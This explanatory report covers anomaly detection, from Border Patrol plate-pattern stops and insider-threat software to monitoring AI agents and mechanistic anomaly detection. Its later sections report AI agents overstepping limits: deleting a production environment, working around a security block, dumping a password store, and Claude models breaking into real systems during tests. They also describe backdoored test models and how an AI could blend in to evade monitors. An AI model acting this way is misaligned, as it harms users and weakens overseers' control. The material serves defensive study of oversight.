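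Officers also keep the tip out of their records. Babb testified that in his reports he typically writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" when another agency has asked for a stop. According to the complaint, the written warning he gave Schott recorded that no search had taken place. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the Border Patrol had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details of its hidden cameras.

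This secrecy helps hide the cameras from smugglers, but it also gives up software's main advantage over an officer's hunch, which is that its precision can be measured. To measure the precision of a travel-pattern rule, an auditor needs to link each flag to the stop that followed and to what the search found. If the report mentions only a lane change, a fruitless search counts against the deputy or nobody, rather than against the rule that prompted the stop.

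### Which error rates are public

The Border Patrol has not published how many vehicles its software flags, how many of those vehicles police then stop, or how many stops turn up contraband. Tau and Burke could not find out how many people the program has affected. One former agent told them that the program had found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another sector knew of no successful interception based on plate patterns alone.

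The first claim would be remarkable if it described the patterns alone. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 on a border highway carries contraband. For 85% of flagged vehicles to carry contraband, a flag would have to multiply the odds by about 5,700. A rule that caught half of the smugglers could then flag only about one harmless driver in 11,000, and many more harmless drivers than that rent a car or make a quick trip to the border. The agent may have counted only the stops he was most confident about, or combined the patterns with tips and other intelligence, so both men could be right.

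Texas agencies publish results for searches in general. The Bexar County sheriff's office reported 536 searches during traffic stops in 2022 and found contraband in 115 of them, or 21%, according to the complaint. That is about twice the rate implied by Babb's remark that nine searches in ten find nothing. Schott's lawyers allege that deputies sometimes fail to report searches that turn up nothing, but Babb's figure would hold across the whole office only if deputies had left out more than 600 such searches. His own unit may also have found contraband less often than other deputies did.

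Other departments report far better results. Across Texas, searches during stops found contraband less than half the time in 2022, according to the Institute for Justice, but several agencies along the highway between Dallas and Austin reported finding it in two-thirds to three-quarters of their searches over five years. Hoodline's *I-35 Bust Bonanza Between Dallas and Austin Raises Eyebrows* (2026), which summarizes a Houston Chronicle analysis, notes that academics and civil liberties advocates doubt these numbers. Agencies could get such rates by leaving out failed searches or by searching only when the evidence is strong. None of the figures separate drivers flagged by software from drivers searched because an officer smelled marijuana.

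Flock's published numbers don't measure how well its software identifies criminals by their movements. Greenwood reports the company's statement that its technology supported more than a million investigations and incidents in 2025, and that over 40% of the customers it surveyed said it had played a part in at least half of their stolen-vehicle recoveries. Finding stolen cars is a benefit, but it involves matching plates against a list, so it is no evidence that software can recognize a smuggler by his route. The ACLU's claim that less than 1% of scanned vehicles have any link to wrongdoing doesn't measure the software's errors either, because it covers everyone who drives past a camera rather than only those the software flags.

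The European Union's law on passenger name records, the details that travelers give when they book a flight, requires member states to compare the records with police databases and allows them to check the records against preset criteria. In a June 2022 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice noted that at least five of every six people whom the automated checks identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out, on human review, to be wrong matches. The figure includes database matches as well as matches to the criteria, so it does not show how often travel patterns alone led to errors. It shows that a government can count such errors and publish the count without revealing the criteria.

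### Cameras that recognize behavior

A plate reader follows a vehicle between places, whereas some newer camera software analyzes what people do within a single view. France tested such software under a law passed in May 2023 for the Paris Olympics. The law banned facial recognition, and a decree limited the software to eight kinds of event:

- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
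- a person or vehicle in a forbidden area
- someone on the ground after a fall
- crowd movements
- overcrowding
- fires

An official committee under Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, evaluated the trial in a report that became public in January 2025. It found that performance varied greatly with the event, the place and the camera. The software detected people in forbidden areas fairly well. It had trouble counting people in dense crowds, and its results for fires, falls and weapons were poor or inconclusive. It also flagged station furniture and cleaning equipment as abandoned luggage. At the national railway, 62% of 270 alerts about abandoned objects were false, and staff considered only 21 alerts relevant. The other 80 or so were presumably real but harmless objects, such as a bag whose owner had stepped away.

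The best results came from detecting people on the tracks, which hardly requires a baseline of normal behavior. An operator draws a line around the tracks on the camera image, and the software reports anyone who crosses it. A second person can confirm on the screen that someone is on the tracks. There is good reason to stop the train whether that person is a drunk passenger, a child chasing a ball or a saboteur, so the alert is useful even though it doesn't indicate intent.

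"Aggressive" or "abnormal" conduct has no such clear definition. Transport for London faced this problem when it tested camera software at Willesden Green station from October 2022 to September 2023. According to documents that Wired obtained and described in 2024, the developers had too few recordings of aggression to train the software on, so they had it look for raised arms instead. People raise their arms in a fight, but also to wave to a friend. The software also flagged children who followed their parents through the ticket gates as possible fare dodgers. Fare dodging is more clearly defined, and staff could correct the mistake by looking at the picture. Mistaking a wave for aggression is harder to correct once an officer is on his way to the platform.

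France's legal authority for the trial expired in March 2025. In April the Constitutional Council struck down an extension on procedural grounds, because lawmakers had attached it to a bill on a different subject.

### When courts accept unusual travel as suspicion

American police need "reasonable suspicion" of a crime to detain someone briefly, a lower standard than the "probable cause" they generally need to search a car without consent. The leading case on travel is *United States v. Sokolow*, a 1989 Supreme Court decision. Federal drug agents had stopped Andrew Sokolow at Honolulu airport when he returned from Miami. He had paid $2,100 for two tickets from a roll of $20 bills, and the name he traveled under did not match the listing for the phone number he gave. He had spent only 48 hours in Miami, although the flights there and back took about 20 hours. He also looked nervous and had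 checked no bags. The agents found more than a kilogram of cocaine.

A federal appeals court had ruled the stop unlawful. It held that traits couriers share with the general public could count only if there was also evidence of ongoing crime and the government documented that the combination did not describe significant numbers of innocent people. In effect, the judges asked for a false positive rate. The Supreme Court rejected this test 7–2. It accepted that each fact was consistent with innocent travel but held that the facts together amounted to reasonable suspicion.

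Weak signs can add up. If each of six independent signs is twice as common among couriers as among other passengers, all six together multiply the odds that a passenger is a courier by 64. Where one passenger in 1,000 is a courier, a passenger with all six signs has about a 6% chance of being one. The chance is lower if some of the signs share a harmless cause. The Court has never set a percentage for reasonable suspicion, so nobody can say whether 6% would be enough.

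Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, joined by Justice William Brennan. He objected that agents adapted their profile of a drug courier to whomever they had stopped, and listed earlier cases in which they had relied on opposite signs:

| Suspicious in one case | Suspicious in another |
|---|---|
| First off the plane | Last off the plane |
| One-way ticket | Round-trip ticket |
| Nonstop flight | Change of planes |
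| No luggage | New suitcases |
| Traveling alone | Traveling with a companion |
| Nervous | Too calm |

Opposite signs cannot both be evidence of guilt in the same setting. If couriers travel alone more often than other passengers do, they travel with a companion less often, so a companion should make an agent less suspicious. The government's best answer is that a sign's meaning depends on the other facts. Two companions who pretend not to know each other are more suspicious than a couple on vacation. That may explain some of the pairs in Marshall's list, but it requires agents to decide which combinations are suspicious before they see the passenger. Schott's lawyers also object that officers at traffic stops cite both too much eye contact and too little.

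Judges do reject some claims of this kind. Techdirt's *Court Shuts Down Trooper's Attempt To Portray New-ish Minivans With Imperfect Drivers* (2018) describes a case in which an officer treated a newer minivan with more than one person in it as a sign of drug trafficking. The court excluded the drugs found in the spare tire because the driver had committed no traffic violation and two people in a newish minivan fell far short of reasonable suspicion. Techdirt's *Federal Judge Says State Troopers’ ‘Kansas Two Step’ Bullshit Violates The Rights* reports that a federal judge also ruled against Kansas troopers who had learned in training to regard anyone on an interstate highway as suspicious because drugs move along interstates, although most other long-distance traffic does too.

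Travel-pattern algorithms seldom face this kind of scrutiny. The Supreme Court allows police to stop a driver for a real traffic violation even if they want to investigate something else, and courts have repeatedly held that police don't need a warrant to use fixed license plate readers. A judge can therefore approve a stop for speeding without learning that software had picked out the car. Schott could contest his stop because his own dashboard camera showed no violation. A driver going five miles per hour over the limit would have had a much harder case, even if the software had no better reason to flag him.

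The same approach is spreading beyond roads. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, cites a report by 404 Media that DHS runs "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams", which flag people for stops and searches because of patterns in their finances. He warns that AI is starting to supply the suspicion that the law expects police to get from evidence. He is arguing for a policy, and his examples don't show how often such flags are wrong. But his complaint that the real reasons for stops are concealed is well founded, because in the cases he cites they came out only through drivers' questions or court proceedings.

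### What European law forbids

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. EU law defines profiling broadly, as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as behavior, location or movements. The ban therefore seems to cover software that rates a driver as a likely smuggler from her travel history alone.

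The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. The Act allows AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Its preamble also says that the ban does not cover tools that predict where customs officers will find drugs, for example from known trafficking routes. An agency might argue that it is scoring a route or a vehicle rather than the driver, but an officer who acts on the score will still stop a person.

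The Court of Justice went further in its 2022 judgment on air travel, ruling out machine learning that could change the criteria for assessing passengers without human review. This was partly because a passenger might be unable to find out why a program had flagged her and so could not challenge the result. The court also required the criteria to take account of evidence against suspicion as well as evidence for it. Applying a similar rule to Schott's trip would have meant considering that he sold equipment to pipeline companies and was driving home from an oil field.

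## Flagging employees and programs on computer networks

An employer usually knows far more about its staff than the Border Patrol knew about Alek Schott. It has a record of each person's job, manager and projects, so it can compare an accountant with other accountants and with her own past behavior, rather than with everyone who drives past a camera. Companies do this with user-behavior analytics, software that learns how each account on a network normally behaves and scores deviations. Many of these products also monitor programs and servers.

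### How an account gets its profile

The software uses logs of logins, file accesses, emails, print jobs, web visits and running programs to calculate daily measurements for each account, such as the number of files copied to removable drives. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a research system called PRODIGAL that calculated more than 100 such measurements for about 5,500 employees, each of whom produced about 1,000 log entries a day.

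A count such as 300 copied files means little without a comparison. PRODIGAL could rank it against the same employee's other days, everyone's counts for that day, or a peer group. Someone who copies 300 files every day stands out from her colleagues, even though the count is normal for her. When a whole office copies its files before a move, the day is unusual for each employee, but they don't stand out from one another. Ranking each day against the employee's other days gave the best results on PRODIGAL's data.

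*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a different kind of profile, which Google has used since 2018. Facade represents an employee by the people she works with, such as those who share her manager or review her code, and a document by the people who opened it recently. A neural network converts each into a list of numbers, and the anomaly score is the distance between the two lists. So a salary table that only payroll staff open scores high when a chip designer opens it. The developers had too few recorded attacks to train on, so they paired employees at random with things other people had opened, and trained the network to tell these invented events from real ones.

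Analysts on the company's security team receive the highest-scoring cases, either as separate alerts or as one ranked list. Goldberg, Young and colleagues favored a single list in *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (2017) because an analyst may not understand how dozens of different detectors work. The analyst looks up what the person was doing, then closes the alert or starts an inquiry.

### An employee changes jobs

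Suppose a bank employee moves from customer support to fraud investigation. She used to open about 30 customer files a day. Now she opens 120, mostly for customers she has never dealt with, and copies some to a shared folder. Someone stealing customer data might do the same.

PRODIGAL's operational version used a rolling baseline of four weeks, or about 20 working days. The employee's first day in the new job would rank above all 20. After two weeks, half of the baseline would come from the new job, and a typical day would rank around the 75th percentile, falling to around the 50th after four weeks. The alerts would stop on their own, as they would for a thief who kept up the same pace for a month.

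Comparing her with her peers could solve the problem sooner, but only if the personnel records are current. While they still list her in support, the software compares her with people who open 30 files a day. Google refreshes Facade's information about each employee daily, and its model doesn't need retraining when someone changes teams. But some of that information comes from meetings and code reviews, so it may take a while to reflect the new job.

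If an alert about a transferred employee reaches an analyst, he can look up the transfer date, ask her manager and close the alert within minutes. The software correctly detected that her behavior had changed but lacked the reason, which was in another database.

A quarter-end deadline is easier to handle because it affects many people at once. When several employees with similar coworkers open similar files at about the same time, Facade discards those events even if they score high. In tests, this cut the number of harmless web requests that analysts had to check before reaching the first attacks by a factor of more than 20, but it made no noticeable difference for documents. Google's developers assume that compromising several employees is much harder for an attacker than compromising one. The filter might also discard evidence of theft by colleagues working together.

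### Planted thieves in a real company

Nobody can tell from ordinary company logs how many thieves a detector misses, because nobody knows how many there are. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, addressed this problem through its Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) program, which paid for PRODIGAL. The program obtained logs from a real company, whose name it kept secret. A separate team led by CERT, a security center at Carnegie Mellon University, added invented misconduct based on real cases to some employees' records. The planted activity affected about 0.2% of employees and 0.08% of user-days (one person's activity on one day). PRODIGAL's developers received the answers only after submitting their scores.

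Researchers often summarize a detector by how often it scores a random hostile case above a random harmless one. By this measure, one of PRODIGAL's general anomaly detectors did extremely well in September 2012, at 97.0%. Another detector reached only 80.6%. Its designers had built it to find one particular scheme, in which an employee recruits colleagues to steal documents. Senator and colleagues also counted how many of the month's 98 planted user-days each detector placed near the top of its list:

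| User-days an analyst reviews | Found with the general detector | Found with the scheme-specific detector |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 9 |
| 500 | 3 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 72 | 48 |

An analyst with time to review 500 user-days would have found 3 planted days with the detector that scored 97.0% and 43 with the scheme-specific detector, which scored 80.6%. The score depends on the ranking of all the user-days, more than 100,000 of them, but the analyst would see only the top 500. The scheme-specific detector scored lower partly because it missed 33 planted days that didn't fit its pattern.

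Its success was also partly luck, since the planted misconduct happened to resemble the scheme its designers had in mind. When Goldberg and colleagues later extended the tests to 16 months and 28 kinds of misconduct, a combination of many detectors generally beat the scheme-specific ones, at least on the percentage measure. The scheme-specific detectors often still ranked a few of the days with planted misconduct very high but missed the rest.

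PRODIGAL's most impressive result came in October 2012, when CERT's team planted two groups of three conspirators. The planted events made up only about half a percent of each conspirator's activity that month. Out of roughly 150,000 user-days, the best detector ranked a day from one group 17th and a day from the other 13th, so an analyst who read the top 17 records would have had a lead on both groups. But the researchers could tell which detector was best only by checking the results against the answer key, and the best detector changed from month to month. They also could not measure the true precision or false alarm rate, because they did not know what the real employees had been doing.

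Google tested Facade on its own network by having fifteen employees act as attackers. They spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, such as plans for unreleased hardware. If analysts had audited the ten people Facade ranked highest each day, they would have found three or four of the fifteen (20% to 27%), or about one attacker in every 40 audits. These figures assume that analysts would recognize every attacker they audited.

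Kantchelian and colleagues also report a false positive rate as low as 0.0003% for single events. At that rate, the detector catches the first of the volunteers' 980 recorded attack events but misses nearly all the others. With 10 billion events a year, it would still produce about 80 false alerts a day.

The test suited Facade because the volunteers were told to look outside their own area, which is what Facade measures. Its developers acknowledge that it cannot detect an employee who steals the files he works on every day. But they also report that within weeks of its introduction it uncovered several serious malicious events that nobody had suspected. That is better evidence that such a system can be worth having than any simulation could provide.

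### Scores from an invented company

Few researchers can get data like Google's or DARPA's, so many use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which simulates the logs of a fictional company. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), one popular version has 1,000 employees and about 32.8 million activities, of which 7,316 are malicious. Seventy employees carry out these malicious activities. They make up 7% of the staff, 35 times the share of malicious employees in ADAMS.

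The simulated ordinary employees are a bigger problem. The dataset's creators generated their behavior by sampling from assumed probabilities, and Kantchelian and colleagues argue that this makes it far more predictable than the behavior they see at Google. A detector that raises few false alarms on this dataset may therefore raise many at a real company. *Chimera* (2025) points out that the threats are artificial too, so a detector can do well by learning the designers' idea of how a thief behaves. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) notes that the data also lack workplace chat, project tickets and code reviews.

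Researchers sometimes overlook these limits. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) calls CERT "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset" and uses it to test whether a method works outside simulation.

Systems that use language models have the same problem. Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, used one model to turn each run of ten log events into 17 risk scores, such as unusual use of USB drives. Another model read the scores in order and labeled each run harmless or malicious. On CERT data, their best version detected 94.5% of the malicious runs with a precision of 48.6%.

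That precision would be remarkable if malicious runs were rare, but they made up 46% of the test, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 46%. The published figures imply that the system flagged about 86% of the harmless runs. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 1.1, slightly below that of the people who judged lies in Bond and DePaulo's studies. The test was hard in one respect, because every harmless run came from an insider's own log, shortly before or after the misconduct. Alghamdi and colleagues say that precision would be lower on a normal stream of activity, and they do not claim a false positive rate for real use. Their system did no better than chance on a second dataset, of network attacks.

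Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, tested a detector that scored a text description of each simulated employee's day by how badly a language model trained on harmless employees predicted it. The text covered the employee's place in the organization and personality as well as the day's activity. The detector ranked an insider's days of misconduct above the same insider's normal days 68% of the time when the score was based on all of the text, and 85% of the time when it was based only on the activity.

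The employee's profile also affected the result. When Angdembay paired the same activity with another person's profile, the model rated each piece of the activity text about 14% less probable on average. An employee could get a higher anomaly score for the same day's work because she had an unusual profile. The usual way of testing detectors can hide this. In Angdembay's data, 99.5% of the comparisons between an incident day and a normal day involved two different people, so a detector could do well by ranking people rather than days.

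Looking inside the model did not give a reliable explanation either. Angdembay removed the five internal features that were most active on days of misconduct. The model's predictions got worse, but by no more on those days than on normal days.

### Wrong alerts and harmless ones

In 2022 Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic published a study of what security analysts think of their alarms, based on a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21. The practitioners complained of very large numbers of false positives. They attributed most of these to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected what it was built to detect but the activity was legitimate.

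The bank employee's alert accurately reported unusual but harmless activity. It would have been inaccurate if the software had confused her account with someone else's or miscounted her files. Both kinds of alert waste an analyst's time, but they need different fixes. An engineer can correct a rule that misidentifies activity. If the rule is right and the activity harmless, switching off the rule would also hide a thief who does the same thing, so the system needs more information, such as the date of a job transfer. Sommer and Paxson had described the same gap between detecting unusual activity and knowing what it means.

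Newer figures seldom separate mistaken alerts from those that were correct but harmless. For example, at the security center where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack, that percentage does not distinguish between the two kinds among the rest. The most detailed recent counts come from companies that sell security products, and those counts cover a new source of harmless alerts.

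### Coding agents that look like intruders

Coding agents are AI programs that write and run code on a developer's computer. They open command shells, install software, read stored passwords and connect to outside servers, all of which intruders also do.

Intezer, a company that sells software for handling security alerts, reviewed 16.9 million alerts and found that about 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, involved AI tools (Fishbein, 2026, *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*). It classified 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as genuine security risks and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. None of the confirmed attacks involved a break-in caused by a company's own agent. Most of the attacks the report describes were fraudulent emails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

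The growth figure is less clear. Fishbein reports a 685% (nearly eightfold) rise between February and June 2026, but describes it in one place as a rise in the alerts' share of the total and in another as a rise in their number. The same report later mentions an 18-fold increase in six months. Intezer also seems to have added customers during the period, which could explain part of an increase in the number of alerts but not in their share.

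"Noise" covers both kinds of false alarm. Some alerts were wrong, such as the ransomware alerts set off by the installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop program. Others described the activity accurately, including some that Intezer counted as risks. One agent needed a single password from a Mac's password store and wrote the entire store to a temporary file. No intruder was involved, but anyone with access to that file could briefly have read every password. Automated software closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts without showing them to anyone and sent 5.4% to a human analyst. The report does not show how many of the risky cases reached a person.

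Sophos, another security company, found similar behavior in one week of data from Windows computers in June 2026. In an example from its *When AI agents look like attackers*, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the programming language Python from its official site, using a Windows tool that intruders often misuse for downloads. The security software blocked it. Codex tried several variations and then, about ten minutes later, switched to a different tool that intruders also use. Changing methods after a block used to be a good sign of a human attacker.

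In another case, an agent decrypted saved browser passwords, almost certainly to automate a browsing session. Sophos considers the alert correct because the act is risky whoever does it. It says the overall shift is "not large yet", and it published only the shares of alert types, so readers can't tell from its data how often agents cause false alarms. Elastic, a third vendor, describes the same difficulty on a Mac, where a trustworthy-looking program launched commands that resembled an attack. There seems to be no independent count of such alerts.

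Many of these alerts came from fixed rules rather than anomaly scores. But the rules still depended on what was normal, because they worked only while harmless programs hardly ever did what the rules described. Suppose a rule fires on half of all compromised computers and, on a given day, on one harmless computer in 100,000. An alert then multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 50,000. If coding agents make the rule fire on one harmless computer in 1,000, the multiplier falls to 500, even though attackers behave the same way and the rule detects as many of them as before.

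Agents also make it harder to profile the people who use them. An agent usually works through its user's account, so the log attributes its actions to her. Commands that a user knew nothing about used to be a strong sign that someone had taken over her computer, but now her agent may have run them. Facade can't profile an agent separately, because it describes people by their coworkers and an agent has none. Fishbein recommends running agents in an isolated environment with limited access, which would make it easier to tell their activity from the user's and limit the damage if an agent misbehaved.

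### Following a whole campaign

The strongest argument for behavioral detection is that a data thief has to take several steps in succession. *Reframing Threat Detection* (Munson, Kichen et al., 2019) makes this argument for esINSIDER, a product of the security company eSentire. An intruder can easily change tools and passwords, but he still has to explore the network, gather the data and send it out. Each step may look ordinary by itself, but a computer that does all three over a few weeks is more suspicious. Because the thief has to complete every step, the defender needs to notice only some of them.

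Three signs of an attack are much stronger evidence than one only if they don't share a harmless cause. A backup server, for example, explores the network, gathers data and sends it as part of its job. esINSIDER therefore also learns which activities are normal on each network. The eSentire report explains the design and illustrates it with a hypothetical interview with an attacker, but it has no section on test results.

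Google's test provides better evidence. It found three or four attackers for ten audits a day by combining each person's actions over a week, counting different kinds of anomaly and ignoring repetitions of the same one. Simpler methods, such as adding up a person's scores or taking the highest, needed orders of magnitude more audits to do as well. When an employee opens 50 similar files for a new project, the last 49 add little to his score, whereas a thief's score keeps rising as he looks through design documents, sales tables and internal websites.

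*ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to investigate alerts. The system records which programs started which others, and which files and connections they used. It then checks whether each program behaves like others of the same name. The Unix command *cat*, for example, normally reads files, so it should not act like a web server. When a program behaves differently, a team of AI agents treats the alert as a lead. The agents propose a harmless explanation or a missing step in an attack, search the records for evidence, and compare what they find with known harmless behavior.

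On public DARPA datasets, which contain staged attacks, the system detected anomalies better than six earlier systems. Yan and colleagues report that the agents dismissed false alarms, found attack steps that the detector had missed and reconstructed nearly complete attacks, for as little as $0.06 a day. They also criticize other researchers for counting every event in a port scan, a search for open connections, as a detected attack. One scan can produce so many events that a detector scores well even if it misses the steps that matter.

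The method needs a short period without attacks to learn its profiles, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs. Coding agents may also make a program's name less informative. A Python process on a developer's computer can read files one minute and run a web server the next, depending on the agent's task.

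## Watching AI systems for unusual behavior

A network log records a coding agent's actions, usually under its user's name. The company that runs the agent can record much more, including the text the agent writes while it plans and the numbers inside the neural network that produces the text. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), overseers typically have one advanced AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, so they can stop the model being reviewed before it does harm.

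Such a monitor can simply look for forbidden acts. To catch misconduct that nobody has thought to forbid, it needs some idea of what is normal, which means something different for each kind of record:

| Record | Possible baseline | Harmless departure |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as commands, file changes and web requests | What this agent, or others with the same job, usually do | The first day on a new kind of task |
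| Written reasoning | The plans and explanations the model usually writes | A problem that needs an unfamiliar method |
| Internal activity | The numbers inside the network when it handles inputs that people have checked | An input unlike any that people have checked |

Overseers look for more than hostile intent. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) also includes mistakes, unauthorized actions and strategies that nobody approved. An agent that deletes a database by mistake does as much damage as one that deletes it on purpose.

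### The case for looking for the unusual

The argument for anomaly detection is stronger here than on an ordinary network, because there are hardly any past attacks to write signatures from. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might notice an AI system operating beyond human control. When the paper came out in June 2026, they knew of no well-documented attack by a fully autonomous AI. They interviewed 14 practitioners and had three experts assess a set of behavioral signs. One of the three, an AI safety researcher, argued that anomaly detection is the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before.

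A 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 supports the argument. A coding agent assigned a routine bug fix caused it by deleting and rebuilding the whole production environment, the live system that customers depend on. The agent had legitimate access, and Bollinger and colleagues report that no standard security alarm went off. A monitor that compared the agent's changes with the usual size of a bug fix could reasonably have flagged them.

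All three experts doubted that timing would reveal an AI, because an AI could choose to be active only when a human would be. They considered its output better evidence and repeatedly mentioned two signs. The first is doing far more than the task requires. For example, a human intruder might disguise only the code he needs to hide, while an AI might disguise the entire program. The second is applying great skill to a trivial goal.

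These signs are meant to distinguish an AI acting alone from a person using one. They are less useful to a company that runs hundreds of agents, because all of its agents work through the night and many do more than anyone asked. Normal use can also apply great skill to a trivial goal, as when a company has an advanced model rename its old files.

Interviewees also raised strong objections. The safety researcher himself noted that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal activity. Another expert pointed out that overseers can observe an AI's behavior but not its goals, and that an AI might pursue a goal so strange that nobody would be watching for its effects. A security engineer said of years of attempts to flag abnormal server and browser behavior automatically, "we never really succeeded at that." Hand-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. Bollinger and colleagues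 did not test the signs on running agents, so their case for anomaly detection rests on expert judgment, and the engineer's experience counts against it.

### Checking how the model reached its answer

An AI system could also do something harmful that looks exactly like something harmless. Paul Christiano (2022) of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed looking for differences inside the model instead, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, an AI system predicts what cameras pointed at a diamond in a vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras, the system may correctly predict a picture of a diamond, just as it would if the diamond were safe, but for a different reason.

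Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to notice the different reason without requiring anyone to understand the whole network. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. People collect trusted inputs, for which they are confident that the model behaves well.
2. They run the model on these inputs and record its internal activity.
3. Software learns what that activity usually looks like.
4. For each new input, the software scores how far the activity departs from the trusted pattern.
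5. If the score passes a threshold, someone investigates the output or discards it.

One common score is the Mahalanobis distance:

*s*(*x*) = √((*a* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*))

Here *a* is the list of internal measurements for input *x*, *μ* is their average over the trusted inputs, and Σ describes how the measurements vary together. Suppose two measurements normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, the distance is 1.0. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, the distance is 4.5, although neither measurement is unusual by itself.

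Christiano wanted to find an explanation for why a model's predictions look as they do on trusted data, and then test whether the same explanation covers a new case. This is more ambitious than measuring a distance, and it requires a mathematical definition of an explanation. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, about the search for that definition and the problem of relating anomalies inside a network to bad behavior. Even a perfect detector of unusual reasons would not solve the second problem, because harmless behavior can also occur for unusual reasons.

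### Models that misbehave on cue

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the simpler approach on models they had trained to misbehave. They trained two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt named a character from one group, such as "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it named a character from another, such as "Bob". The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

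The trusted set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with new names from both groups. The table shows how often the detectors scored a random Bob-like case above a random Alice-like one, where guessing would give 50%:

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
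| Squaring | 96% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| City populations | 91% | 99% | 49% | 58% |
| Sentiment | 49% | 76% | 53% | 74% |

Both models had learned the faulty rule for all four tasks, but the average detector did no better than guessing on the sentiment task. No detector worked for every model and task. The "best" columns also overstate how well detection would work in practice, because an operator without the answers would not know which detector to choose or which layer of the network to examine.

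An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well by noticing that a prompt didn't mention Alice. Johnston and colleagues added more names to prevent this. Detection then improved on only one task and got much worse on many others. Some of the earlier success apparently came from treating an unfamiliar name as a sign of misconduct.

The scores also depended more on how the model reached an answer than on whether the answer was wrong. With one common detector on Mistral, the figure was 84% for questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer and 81% where it gave a wrong one. This might expose a bad rule before it does any harm, but an operator who wants to find only wrong answers would count flagged right answers as false alarms.

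These percentages aren't tied to a particular false positive rate, but we can estimate how the detectors would perform at one. The best method that trained only on trusted data averaged 85% for Mistral and 76% for Llama. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then at a false positive rate of 1% such detectors would catch about 20% of the faulty cases for Mistral and 9% for Llama. If one case in 10,000 were faulty, only about one flag in 500 would be correct for Mistral, and fewer for Llama. Real scores may not follow bell curves, but a detector with a respectable average can still raise many false alarms.

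Running several detectors wouldn't necessarily help. Detectors that examined internal activity tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations as high as 0.99 between their results. Those that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two types did not improve performance.

Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be useful for low-stakes tasks, such as discarding suspicious training examples, but consider it too unreliable for high-stakes use. Llama, the more capable model, was also harder to monitor, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

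### New tasks and old habits

Agents are useful partly because people can give them tasks that nobody has tried before. Suppose a company has trusted records of an agent writing code and then asks it to translate a contract. The agent's commands, reasoning and internal activity may all differ from those records for the harmless reason that the task is new. Image classifiers have a similar difficulty with unfamiliar photographs.

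*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a more refined way of comparing internal processing. It makes many small changes to a trained network and records how the network's error on each input changes. If the network handles two inputs the same way, their errors should rise and fall together. The test network contained a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its answer, such as a checkerboard pattern that makes it label an image as an airplane. The method separated images with the trigger from clean ones, but it also separated out images that merely came from outside the training data. The different types of unusual image formed distinct groups, which would help an investigator, who would still have to find out which group was dangerous.

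Monitoring for unusual behavior can also miss bad habits. If a model cuts a particular corner in 5% of its ordinary tasks, a density model gives that behavior the same score as any equally common harmless behavior. A habit that the model showed in every task would have a score of zero.

Trusted data may also contain the behavior a detector is meant to catch. Suppose human reviewers unknowingly preferred flattering answers throughout a model's training. The model would then normally give flattering answers, and the reviewers would probably approve them for the trusted set. A detector trained on that set would be more likely to flag a blunt answer than a flattering one. To keep flattery out of the baseline, the reviewers would need to recognize it, and if they could do that, they could look for it directly.

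The misconduct Anthropic found in four security incidents in 2026 was partly of this kind. During tests of their hacking skills, its Claude models broke into real systems after being told they had no internet access. Anthropic attributed the three incidents it examined closely to recklessness and to reasoning that favored whatever let the model continue. It had reported milder forms of both in earlier models. A detector whose baseline included ordinary transcripts from those earlier models might therefore have treated the early signs as normal, although it could still have flagged the attacks.

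### When most of the agents joined in

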